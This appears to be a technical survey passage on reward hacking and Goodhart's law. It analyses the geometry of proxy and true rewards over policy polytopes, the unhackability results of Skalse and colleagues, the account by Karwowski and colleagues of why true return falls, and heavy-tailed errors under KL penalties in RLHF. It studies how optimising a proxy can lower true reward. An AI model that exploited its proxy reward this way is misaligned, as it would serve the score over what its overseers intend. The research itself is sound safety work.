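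The lower limit depends on the polytope's thickness. If the polytope contains a ball of radius r with the same dimension as the polytope, a step of length 2r in this worst direction fits inside it. So for some pair of policies, the loss is at least 2r ‖MR₀‖ sin θ even though the proxy return has not fallen.

In the three-action example, these limits are 0.53 and 0.92. The actual worst case is a gap of 0.84 between two policies with the same proxy return. One always takes A, and the other takes B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. If the angle were one degree, the upper limit would be less than 0.02.

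The guarantee is weaker in large environments. The limits are proportional to ‖MR₀‖, but the gap between the best and worst possible true returns may be much smaller, for example if policies can rarely reach the states that hold most of the true reward. A loss that is small compared with ‖MR₀‖ may then be a large share of that gap.

### Unhackable rewards

The strictest demand on a proxy is that raising its return should never lower the true return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

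J₀(π) < J₀(π′) and J₁(π) > J₁(π′)

Two rewards are *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. A change may still raise one return and leave the other where it is. The definition treats the two rewards symmetrically and involves neither a starting policy nor a training algorithm. Skalse and colleagues deliberately left out the path of training because optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and behaviour can jump suddenly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses correlation under a reference policy, is less strict.

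"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another with a higher true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much. A proxy that gives every room a reward of 1 when their true rewards differ can also be hackable or unhackable. It is unhackable if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen.

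These examples work only because the robot cannot randomise. Suppose it could clean the attic with probability 0.5 and do nothing otherwise. Under the proxy for the attic and bedroom, this policy would have a return of 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen would have a return of 0, while the true returns are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general theorem that covers this case. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the whole set must rank all of its policies in the same order. A set of policies is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, such as the policies that give every action a positive probability.

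For any occupancy measure inside the open set, the measures with the same true return form a flat surface through it, and those with the same proxy return form another. These surfaces are straight lines in the triangle of the three-action example. If they cross, they divide the neighbourhood into four wedges, and moving from that measure into two of the wedges raises one return and lowers the other. The open set reaches into every wedge, so the rewards are hackable. They can be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide and both returns increase towards the same side, which makes the projected angle zero.

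*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem differently, by comparing the gradients of the two returns with respect to the action probabilities. If the gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the open set, the two returns rank those policies identically. Otherwise, some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other. This argument does not require returns to be linear in any quantity, so it also covers a correct reward combined with a faulty model of the environment's transitions.

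The theorem still applies to good policies alone, because the policies whose proxy return is within some small ε of the maximum contain an open set, and so do the nearly deterministic ones. In the three-action example, taking B with probability 0.99 and A otherwise has a proxy return of 0.998 and a true return of 0.208. "Always B" has a higher proxy return, 1.000, but a lower true return, 0.200. This reversal is small, but the definition includes reversals of any size.

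### Finite sets of policies

The result is more favourable for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues show that for every reward on such a set, there is another non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it and ranks the policies differently. The proof gradually changes the reward R₁ into −R₁. Before two policies with different returns can swap places in the ranking, their returns must become equal. The first reward that creates such a tie therefore ranks the policies differently from R₁ without reversing any pair.

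*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the theorem holds only if the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line, a condition the original statement omits. If they do, the first tie makes all policies equal, and the resulting reward is trivial. The simplest case is a set of two policies. A reward puts one of them first, puts the other first or is trivial, so no partner of the required kind exists. The correction is minor because most sets of interest meet the condition.

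In the three-action example, the proxy (1, 1, 0) represents a camera that cannot distinguish removed dirt from hidden dirt. This proxy is unhackable on the three deterministic policies because it ties A with B but does not reverse the true ranking of any pair. Even so, "always B" is one of its optimal policies, with a true return of 0.20. The proxy is hackable on the set of all policies because tossing a fair coin between A and C has a lower proxy return than always taking B (0.5 against 1) but a higher true return (0.5 against 0.2).

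The environment can limit which policies a reward can tie while preserving the rest of their order. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, where each action leads to a different state. Its four deterministic policies have 24 possible strict orderings, but rewards can produce only 12 of them. In one of these 12, a reward can tie the two worst policies while preserving the rest of the order, but no non-trivial reward can tie the middle two this way.

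On an infinite set of policies that contains no open set, a proxy can be hackable or unhackable. The proxy (1, 0, 0) is unhackable on the set that contains "always A" and all mixtures of B and C, because every mixture has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of at most 0.2. The same proxy is hackable on the set that contains "always B" and all mixtures of A and C. Taking A with probability 0.1 and C otherwise has a higher proxy return than "always B" (0.1 against 0) but a lower true return (0.1 against 0.2).

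### Opposite rankings and actual declines

For non-trivial rewards, if the projected angle is above zero, the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, but training does not necessarily move from one of those policies to the other. Skalse and colleagues likewise write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their symmetric definition also counts complex behaviour with a high true return and a low proxy return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to discover. Their example is a system that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

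They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that these rewards are hackable, but it does not follow that they cannot be safely optimized, because the theorem does not address the size of the losses or the path of training. As refinements, they suggest ignoring reversals that lower true return by less than some ε, and weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter the policies involved.

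Four proxies for the three-action example show the difference. All four are hackable on the set of all policies. The last column describes how the true return, which starts at 0.40, changes as optimisation pressure increases.

| Proxy rewards (A, B, C) | Projected angle | Order of A and B | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9, 0) | 44° | correct | rises to 1.00 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 49° | tied | rises to 0.60 |
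| (0.8, 1, 0) | 60° | reversed | rises to 0.48, then falls to 0.20 |
| (0.1, 1, 0) | 104° | reversed | falls to 0.20 |

For the proxies (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the true return cannot fall anywhere on the curve. Its slope is the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy, which equals a sum over pairs of actions:

Cov(R₀, R₁) = Σᵢ﹤ⱼ π(i) π(j) (R₀(i) − R₀(j)) (R₁(i) − R₁(j))

A term is negative only if the proxy reverses the order of the two actions, and these proxies don't reverse any pair. They rank some mixtures of actions incorrectly, but increasing the optimisation pressure never replaces a mixture with one that has lower true reward.

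The starting policy also matters. If training with the proxy (0.8, 1, 0) starts from an even mixture of B and C and only reweights the actions already in use, the policy never takes A. The true return then rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.20, even though the projected angle is still 60 degrees.

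## Why the true reward turns down: the geometry of the policy space

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop in true return by the path training takes through the policy polytope. The true and proxy returns are both linear on the polytope, so the true return can't rise and then fall unless the path bends. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true return while still raising the proxy return.

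### Steepest ascent

The account assumes that training roughly follows *steepest ascent*, which moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. A unit vector t is an available direction at a given occupancy measure if a short enough step along t stays inside the polytope. Steepest ascent picks the available direction with the largest t · R₁ and follows it to the boundary. It then chooses again, and stops when no available direction raises the proxy return. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to behave similarly because those algorithms also follow gradients.

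In the interior of the polytope, the path can take any direction that respects the flow constraints, so it moves in the direction of the projected proxy MR₁. Per unit of distance, the proxy return rises by ‖MR₁‖ and the true return changes by ‖MR₀‖ cos θ, where θ is the projected angle. If θ is below 90 degrees, the true return therefore rises while the path stays in the interior.

On each face of the polytope, some entry ω(s, a) is zero, so the policy never takes action a in state s. A path that reaches this face cannot reduce that entry further, so it turns and follows the projection of MR₁ onto the face until it reaches another face and turns again. The whole path is a chain of straight segments. At each bend, the true return may begin to fall or keep rising.

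### The condition at a face

A short calculation shows exactly when the true return falls after the first bend. Let u₀ and u₁ be the projected true reward and the projected proxy, both rescaled to length 1. Let n be the face's outward normal, the vector of length 1 that points straight out of the polytope through the face while still respecting the flow constraints. On the face, steepest ascent follows the part of u₁ that lies along the face, which is u₁ − (u₁ · n)n. The true return changes in proportion to

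u₀ · (u₁ − (u₁ · n)n) = cos θ − cos ψ₀ cos ψ₁

where ψ₀ is the angle between the true reward and the normal, and ψ₁ is the angle between the proxy and the normal. The true return falls if and only if

cos θ < cos ψ₀ cos ψ₁

Suppose θ is below 90 degrees, so cos θ is positive. The path was heading towards the face, so cos ψ₁ is positive, and the inequality can hold only if cos ψ₀ is positive too. Since cos ψ₀ is at most 1, the product of cos ψ₀ and cos ψ₁ is at most cos ψ₁. Therefore cos θ < cos ψ₁, so θ > ψ₁. This means the true reward must make a larger angle with the proxy than the normal does.

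Karwowski and colleagues state this last condition in their appendix, and it explains why a proxy close to the true reward is safer. It also shows that a proxy close to the normal is dangerous. The return of such a proxy is almost the same for all policies on the face, changing by only ‖MR₁‖ sin ψ₁ per unit of distance, and even a fairly accurate proxy can get such small differences wrong. But the condition is only necessary, so the true return can keep rising even when the proxy meets it.

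The exact condition can also be written in terms of the projected rewards, without any angles. For the face where ω(s, a) = 0, the true return falls if and only if

MR₀ · MR₁ < MR₀(s, a) MR₁(s, a) / m

where m is the diagonal entry of the projection matrix M for the pair (s, a). The left side is the total rate at which the true return rises as the path moves along MR₁. The right side is the part of that rate that comes from reducing ω(s, a), which becomes impossible at the face.

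### The path of the three-action example

In the three-action example, the projected proxy is (0.2, 0.4, −0.6). Starting from the uniform policy, steepest ascent adds multiples of this vector until the probability of C reaches zero, at (4/9, 5/9, 0). The path then turns and follows the edge of the triangle to "always B".

| Policy (a, b, c) | Proxy return | True return | True return if the true rewards are 0, 1, 0.2 |
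|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (4/9, 5/9, 0) | 0.911 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The outward normal of this edge is proportional to (1, 1, −2), which is 10.9 degrees from the proxy and 49.1 degrees from the true reward. The product of the two cosines is 0.982 × 0.655 = 0.643. This is greater than cos 60° = 0.5, so the true return must fall along the edge.

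The form without angles shows where the fall comes from. The total rate MR₀ · MR₁ is 0.28 and m is 2/3, so reducing the probability of C contributes (−0.4)(−0.6)/(2/3) = 0.36. The remaining −0.08 comes from moving probability from A to B. This movement lowers the true return from the start of training, but the gain from reducing C is larger, so the true return falls only once the probability of C reaches zero.

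The last column of the table uses different true rewards: 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.2 for C. Their projected angle to the proxy is also 60 degrees, and the true return is the same as before up to the bend. It then rises to 1.00 instead of falling to 0.20. These true rewards lie on the opposite side of the proxy, 70.9 degrees from the normal, and the product of the cosines is 0.321, below 0.5. So the projected angle does not determine whether the true return falls, and the true return can keep rising even when the normal is closer to the proxy than the true reward is.

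The direction of the proxy's error matters as well as its size. With the original true rewards, rotating the proxy towards B produces a drop in true return once the angle exceeds 49 degrees, while rotating it towards C produces one only beyond 71 degrees. If the proxy stays fixed and the true reward is equally likely to lie in any direction within 90 degrees of it, the true return turns down in 44% of cases. This effect of direction may help explain why the angle accounts for only 8% of the variance in drop height in the experiments with random environments.

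### Whether more optimisation makes a fall more likely

Karwowski and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases from one segment of a steepest-ascent path to the next. In the three-action example, it falls from 0.748 before the bend to 0.141 after it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy return rises faster from ω₂ to ω₃ than it did from ω₁ to ω₂. The polytope is convex, so the straight line from ω₁ to ω₃ stays inside it. This line achieves the same total gain as the route through ω₂ and is no longer, so its rate is at least the length-weighted average of the rates on the two segments, which is higher than the rate from ω₁ to ω₂. The line to ω₃ would therefore have been a better direction at ω₁, which contradicts the fact that steepest ascent follows the best direction.

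From this result Karwowski and colleagues infer that a fall in true return becomes more likely as optimisation continues. The rate on each segment is ‖MR₁‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the direction of movement and the projected proxy. If the rate never increases, φ never decreases. A true reward at an angle θ from the proxy can fall only if θ + φ exceeds 90 degrees, so more of the possible true rewards are at risk on later segments. (The authors also use this condition to decide when training should stop.)

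The inference holds on average over possible true rewards, but it can fail for any particular one. To see both, add a fourth action D to the three-action example, with a proxy reward of 1.1 and a true reward of 0.6. The projected angle is then 58 degrees. Starting from the uniform policy, steepest ascent gives up C, then A, then B:

| Actions in use at the end of the segment | φ during the segment | Proxy return at the end | True return at the end |
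|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (start) | – | 0.725 | 0.450 |
| A, B, D | 0° | 0.983 | 0.572 |
| B, D | 75.5° | 1.060 | 0.440 |
| D | 85.3° | 1.100 | 0.600 |

The true return falls as the policy shifts away from A, the best action under the true reward. It then recovers as D replaces B and ends higher than at any earlier point. Stopping when the true return begins to fall would therefore be a mistake here. The normalised drop height is zero, even though the true return fell by 0.13 along the way.

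If the true reward were instead chosen at random from all those at 60 degrees to the proxy, the probability that the true return falls would be zero on the first segment, 45% on the next and 48% on the last. This probability cannot exceed 50% for any angle below 90 degrees. If the polytope also had 100 dimensions and the path had the same values of φ, the probabilities would be zero, about 7% and about 32%. In large environments, then, optimising further can considerably raise the risk that the true return falls.

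As one step in their argument, Karwowski and colleagues write that the angle between the proxy and the normal of the boundary decreases along the path, which is wrong if taken literally. In the four-action example, this angle rises from 14.5 degrees at the face where C reaches zero to 96 degrees at the face where A reaches zero. The claim is correct if "normal" means the part of the proxy that all the current faces together prevent the path from following. The angle between the proxy and that part falls from 14.5 to 4.7 degrees.

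### The two-state example

Karwowski and colleagues illustrated the account with an environment that has two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and equally likely starting states. Its policy polytope is two-dimensional, so the whole path can be drawn. They trained policies on two proxies at 30 levels of optimisation pressure, using maximal causal entropy. With one proxy, the true return rose and then fell.

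According to the text, this was the proxy with the smaller angle to the true reward. That would be an awkward result for an explanation in which larger angles are more dangerous. The reward tables show that the text has the angles the wrong way round:

| Reward | State 0, action 0 | State 0, action 1 | State 1, action 0 | State 1, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.170 | 0.228 | 0.538 | 0.064 |
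| Proxy without a drop | 0.248 | 0.196 | 0.467 | 0.089 |
| Proxy with a drop | 0.325 | 0.165 | 0.396 | 0.114 |

Apart from rounding, every entry in the middle row is the average of the entries above and below it. Projection is linear, so the projected middle vector is also the average of the other two and lies between them. The proxy without a drop must therefore have the smaller angle, whatever the transition probabilities are. With this correction, the example agrees with the explanation.

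Karwowski and colleagues say the drop appears when the angle passes a critical threshold, at which the policy ends up at a different corner of the polytope. Such a threshold exists when the proxy rotates steadily away from the true reward in one direction, as these proxies do. But the threshold can differ between proxies in the same environment, as the values of 49 and 71 degrees in the three-action example show.

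### The three-state example

The paper's appendix adds an environment with three states and two actions, where the path can bend more than once. In states 0 and 1, one action leads to state 0 with probability 0.9 and the other leads to state 1 with probability 0.9. State 2 is separate, and a run that starts there never leaves. Karwowski and colleagues computed exact steepest-ascent paths for five proxies, ranging from the true reward to a different reward function.

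Recomputing the angle from the tables gives 60.0 degrees for the most distant proxy, the same as in the three-action example. If training starts from the uniform policy and each starting state is equally likely, the path for this proxy has three segments:

| Segment | Choice settled at the end | φ | True return at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | – | 0.167 |
| 1 | State 1: always action 1 | 0° | 0.212 |
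| 2 | State 0: always action 0 | 29° | 0.224 |
| 3 | State 2: always action 1 | 82° | 0.196 |

The true return keeps rising after the first bend and falls only after the second one. The normalised drop height is about 0.15.

The true return falls because of state 2, where the true rewards are 0.263 for action 0 and 0.034 for action 1, while the proxy rewards are 0.161 and 0.181. The proxy therefore gives a slightly higher reward to the action that is much worse. By the second bend, the probability of action 0 in state 2 has dropped from 50% to 36%, but improvements in the other two states outweigh this loss. On the last segment, those states have nothing left to improve, so the true return falls. If the five proxies are evenly spaced, this is the only one that ranks the actions in state 2 incorrectly, and the other four lead to the policy with the highest possible true return.

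This suggests a more concrete reason to expect the true reward to fall late in training. Steepest ascent tends to settle choices that make a large difference to the proxy reward before those that make a small one. If the proxy's errors are of similar size everywhere, they are more likely to reverse a small difference than a large one, so the mistaken choices tend to be settled last. The three-action example follows this pattern, since the proxy separates A from B by only 0.2 but puts both at least 0.8 above C. If the designer gets a large difference badly wrong, for instance by giving a very high reward to a harmful action, the true reward should fall much earlier.

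### The paths of other algorithms

The direction of steepest ascent depends on how distance is measured, and common algorithms do not use straight-line distance between occupancy measures. *Natural policy gradient* methods rescale each update by how much it changes the policy. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) proves that, when a policy has a separate parameter for every state-action pair, many of these methods follow gradient paths through the polytope under a curved measure of distance.

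Milosevic and Scherf similarly interpret each update of TRPO and PPO, two widely used training algorithms, as a step of *mirror descent* on the set of occupancy measures. Such a step maximises the estimated gain in return minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. For these algorithms, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits. With one state and very small steps, the updates follow the exponential-weights path used to measure optimisation pressure.

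The measure of distance determines how much each action counts. With one state, the true return changes in proportion to a sum over actions. For steepest ascent in the interior, every action has the same weight:

Σₐ (R₀(a) − R̄₀)(R₁(a) − R̄₁)

Here R̄₀ and R̄₁ are the plain averages of the rewards. On the exponential-weights path, the corresponding sum is the covariance under the current policy:

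Σₐ π(a)(R₀(a) − J₀)(R₁(a) − J₁)

For an ordinary policy gradient on a softmax policy, whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its parameters, the sum has π(a)² in place of π(a), so rare actions count even less. At the uniform policy, the three sums have the same sign, and the projected angle predicts whether the true return will initially rise under any of these methods. At other policies, the sums can have different signs.

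A softmax policy also never reaches a face, because its action probabilities can approach zero but never equal it. Its path curves gradually where steepest ascent would turn sharply. On the exponential-weights path of the three-action example, the true return peaks at 0.482, while C still has a probability of 8%. This peak is lower than the 0.556 of steepest ascent because the policy shifts substantial probability from A to B before it has removed nearly all of it from C. Both paths end at "always B", and on both the true return falls once the gain from reducing C is smaller than the loss from replacing A. In the four-action example, the true return follows the same pattern as under steepest ascent, rising from 0.45 to 0.53, dipping to 0.51 and ending at 0.60.

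In their main experiments, Karwowski and colleagues approximate steepest ascent with maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality. They consider the exact path infeasible to compute because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. This reason is not convincing, because the flow constraints and the |S||A| non-negativity conditions describe the polytope completely. Finding the steepest direction is therefore a quadratic programme that does not require a list of corners. It would still require a lot of computation in large environments, but comparing the exact and approximate paths directly in small ones seems possible.

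### Starting close to a face

The guarantee of an initial rise is most useful when training starts well inside the polytope, for example from the uniform policy. But a pretrained language model starts close to many of the polytope's faces, because it gives almost every possible response a probability near zero.

Suppose training in the three-action example starts from a policy that takes C only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. Its true return is 0.594. Steepest ascent raises this to 0.599 before the path reaches the edge, and then lowers it to 0.20. On the exponential-weights path, the true return falls from the start, because the covariance of the two rewards under this policy is negative (−0.034). The projected angle is still 60 degrees, so an angle below 90 degrees does not guarantee an initial rise in true return for an algorithm that weights actions by their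 current probability.

A different starting policy can produce a much larger rise. If the policy takes A and C about equally often and B once in a million times, the exponential-weights path first replaces C with A, and the true return climbs to almost 1.00. For a long time B is too rare to affect the return much, but it has the highest proxy reward, so it eventually replaces A and the true return falls to 0.20. Steepest ascent increases B's probability at once, however rare B is, so the true return peaks at only 0.73.

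Proposition 3 does not hold for these paths either. Suppose there are three actions with proxy rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1, and the initial policy almost never takes the third. The exponential-weights path first moves probability from the first action to the second, which raises the proxy return by about 0.07 per unit of distance. Once the third action is common enough to gain probability quickly, the rate is about ten times higher. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to be approximately concave, meaning that the rate declines as in Proposition 3. This is plausible for training from a uniform policy, but much less so when the behaviour with the highest proxy reward is initially rare.

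### Policies that a network cannot represent

The proof of Proposition 3 also assumes that training can reach every point of the polytope, including those on the straight line between any two points on the training path. A neural network with fewer parameters than state-action pairs can usually represent only some policies, and those policies need not form a convex set. Milosevic and Scherf call the map from network parameters to occupancy measures "highly non-convex", so an algorithm may also stop at a local optimum and never reach the corner with the highest proxy return.

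Such limits can help or harm. Suppose the policy in the three-action example must take C at least 20% of the time. This limit acts as a new face, closer to the start than the old one. Steepest ascent reaches it when the true return is 0.46, and the true return then falls to 0.16, so the peak is earlier and lower than without the limit. If the policy can instead take B at most 60% of the time, the true return still peaks at 0.556 but ends at 0.52, which avoids nearly all of the fall.

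*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a general bound for restricted sets of policies. Suppose the proxy's error for a policy at distance d from the starting policy is at most ε(d), where ε never decreases as d grows. If training can only reach policies within distance D, the proxy cannot overestimate any of them by more than ε(D). The bound limits the overestimate training could find, but it does not predict whether an algorithm will find it or whether the true return will rise first. The bound is informative only if someone can establish a useful ε for the actual evaluator, which the paper treats as a separate empirical problem.

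## Other formal explanations: omitted features, heavy-tailed errors and selection among samples

The geometric account explains the drop in true reward in terms of the faces of the policy polytope. Other explanations start from the features the proxy omits, the distribution of its errors, or the way a system uses it to choose among samples. Each has theorems, some of which need correcting.

### Proxies that omit something valuable

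In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes that people value. True utility increases with every attribute, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Raising any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources. A robot moves continuously through feasible states until the proxy utility approaches its highest feasible value.

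Their example is a system that recommends content. The attributes are ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, their squares can add up to at most 100, and the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and treats the attributes in each pair equally:

| Stage | Revenue, engagement (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Proxy utility | True utility |
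|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Because the constraint uses squares, raising an attribute by a given amount requires a larger reduction in the others as that attribute grows. At the start, a small reduction in diversity allows an increase in revenue about seven times as large. Once all four attributes equal 5, the exchange is one for one, and the loss required for any further gain in revenue or engagement outweighs that gain.

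The main theorem concerns acceptable states, which are the feasible states whose true utility is at least some level u. If these states form a compact (closed and bounded) set for every u, then optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. At the acceptable state with the highest proxy utility, lowering the omitted attribute frees resources for an attribute in the proxy, so some other feasible state has a higher proxy utility. That state cannot be acceptable, so complete optimisation has to leave the acceptable set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy and a path of optimisation that keeps returning to a true utility of at least u.

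Compactness fails when trade-offs never get worse. For example, if true utility is the sum of two attributes and the constraint also limits their sum, moving resources from one to the other leaves true utility unchanged. A lower bound on the omitted attribute also limits the loss of true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example does not meet the theorem's conditions, although they state that it does. Negative values have positive squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. Optimisation therefore stops at zero, and true utility never falls below 14.14.

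The theorem guarantees that true utility eventually falls, but not that it rises first. A separate result gives a condition for the rise, based on each attribute's *sensitivity*, its marginal effect on true utility divided by its marginal use of resources. If the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes nothing, small increases in proxy utility also increase true utility. In the example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes at the start. If the proxy instead covered diversity and well-being, true utility would fall from 16 to 14.14 without rising first.

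One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a true gain. In the example, this prevents any improvement because the resources are already in use, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also change the proxy. Optimising revenue and diversity while the other two attributes stay fixed raises true utility from 16 to 18, and then optimising engagement and well-being raises it to the maximum of 20. This method requires someone who knows the current sensitivities and can change the proxy in time.

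The three-action example has a similar structure if hidden dirt counts as an omitted attribute. The value of this attribute is the true reward minus the proxy reward, which is 0.2 for A, −0.8 for B and 0 for C. The limited resource is probability, which the policy divides among the three actions. Raising the proxy return from 0.80 to 1.00 lowers the best attainable value of the omitted attribute from 0.2 to −0.8. However, true utility can become arbitrarily low in the theorem but not in a finite decision process, where returns are bounded.

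### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. To keep the model where those rewards are reliable, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀, from which training starts. The training objective is

E_π[proxy reward] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

with KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₓ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum runs over responses x, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

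Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty can fail. They write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows. Extreme values of such a distribution are rare, but still common enough that the penalty for favouring them can stay small.

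Suppose one proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, and another exceeds t with probability e^(−t). In each case, a new policy raises the probability of exceeding t to 10/t and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities of responses unchanged.

| Original tail | Threshold t | New probability above t | Mean proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.5 → 16.5 | 0.15 |
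| 1/t³ | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1.5 → 16.5 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 → 11 | 9.9 |
| e^(−t) | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1 → 11 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, raising the threshold makes the same gain almost free. With the exponential tail, the cost stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove the general statement: if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has a mean proxy reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen ε. The result carries over to language models because a policy can multiply the probabilities of all high-scoring texts by the same factor, one token at a time.

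If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence cannot improve it by much. The proxy reward is then enormous while the true value stays near its starting level. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their theorem the true value stalls rather than collapses. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and they think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the divergence without limit, in which case the true value might still improve. A bounded reward prevents the problem, so strictly speaking no finite decision process has it. The theorem applies to finite systems only as an approximation, when some errors are very large compared with the rest.

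The opposite result holds for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the probability of each response by a number proportional to

e^((V + X)/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β)

Since V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The true value therefore rises exactly as it would if the proxy had no errors, and if V is unbounded, it grows without limit as β approaches 0. This argument holds only if the tails are lighter than any exponential, because otherwise the optimal policy does not exist once β is small enough.

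### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. The Pythia-based model's scores for random strings of tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The distribution of Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings was ambiguous, but random strings are a poor stand-in for a language model's output.

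Sampling cannot reveal very rare texts, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with an adversarial optimisation method. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the mean reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35. A policy with the same divergence could instead produce only the best two or so responses in every million. These strings were therefore not an efficient way to raise the reward, but the search covered only Starling and a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

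Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that true scores eventually declined. Kwa and colleagues conclude that, if reward models generally have light tails, the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value. They acknowledge that better searches might still find heavy tails, or that Gao's reward models might have had heavier ones.

In the three-action example, the errors are −0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C. Their covariance with the true reward is −0.093 under the uniform policy, so they are far from independent of it. The KL penalty with β = 1/b produces exactly the exponential-weights curve, so the true return still rises and then falls. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not favour the better direction, because "always A" and "always B" have the same KL divergence from the uniform policy (log 3, or about 1.10).

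### Strong, weak and benign forms

A simpler model of optimisation keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected responses returns to its starting level as t grows. It never falls below that level, because responses with higher true value are more likely to pass the threshold. The average therefore rises and then falls back, with no net harm.

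El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call over-optimisation weak Goodhart if it is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and define four outcomes as the threshold rises:

- *No Goodhart*: proxy and goal stay positively correlated among the selected cases, and the goal approaches its maximum.
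- *Benign*: the correlation disappears, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the goal's average stays below some level short of the maximum.
- *Strong*: the goal approaches its minimum.

These definitions describe only the limit. In the three-action example, raising the threshold first removes C and then A, so the true return rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and then falls to 0.20. The result is weak by these definitions because 0.20 is above the minimum of 0, even though optimisation has halved the true return from its initial 0.40.

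For a goal and error that are jointly Gaussian, with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average goal above a high threshold m is approximately

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume a > b, which guarantees that a + c is positive, so the average goal rises with the proxy. Without that assumption, light tails do not guarantee this. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so the average goal falls without limit as m grows. There is still no peak, because the average goal is a fixed multiple of the average proxy and can only move in one direction.

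Their other case, which does produce a peak, has an exponentially distributed goal with mean 1 and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is small. With b = 3 and η = 1 in their notation, the average goal rises from 1 to about 1.8 near a threshold of 4, drops below 1 before the threshold reaches 7, and then approaches 0, its minimum. Moderately high proxy values often come from a high goal, but extreme ones come almost entirely from errors, and the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that a lighter error tail makes the goal fall faster in this case, so the way error and goal depend on each other can matter as much as the tail.

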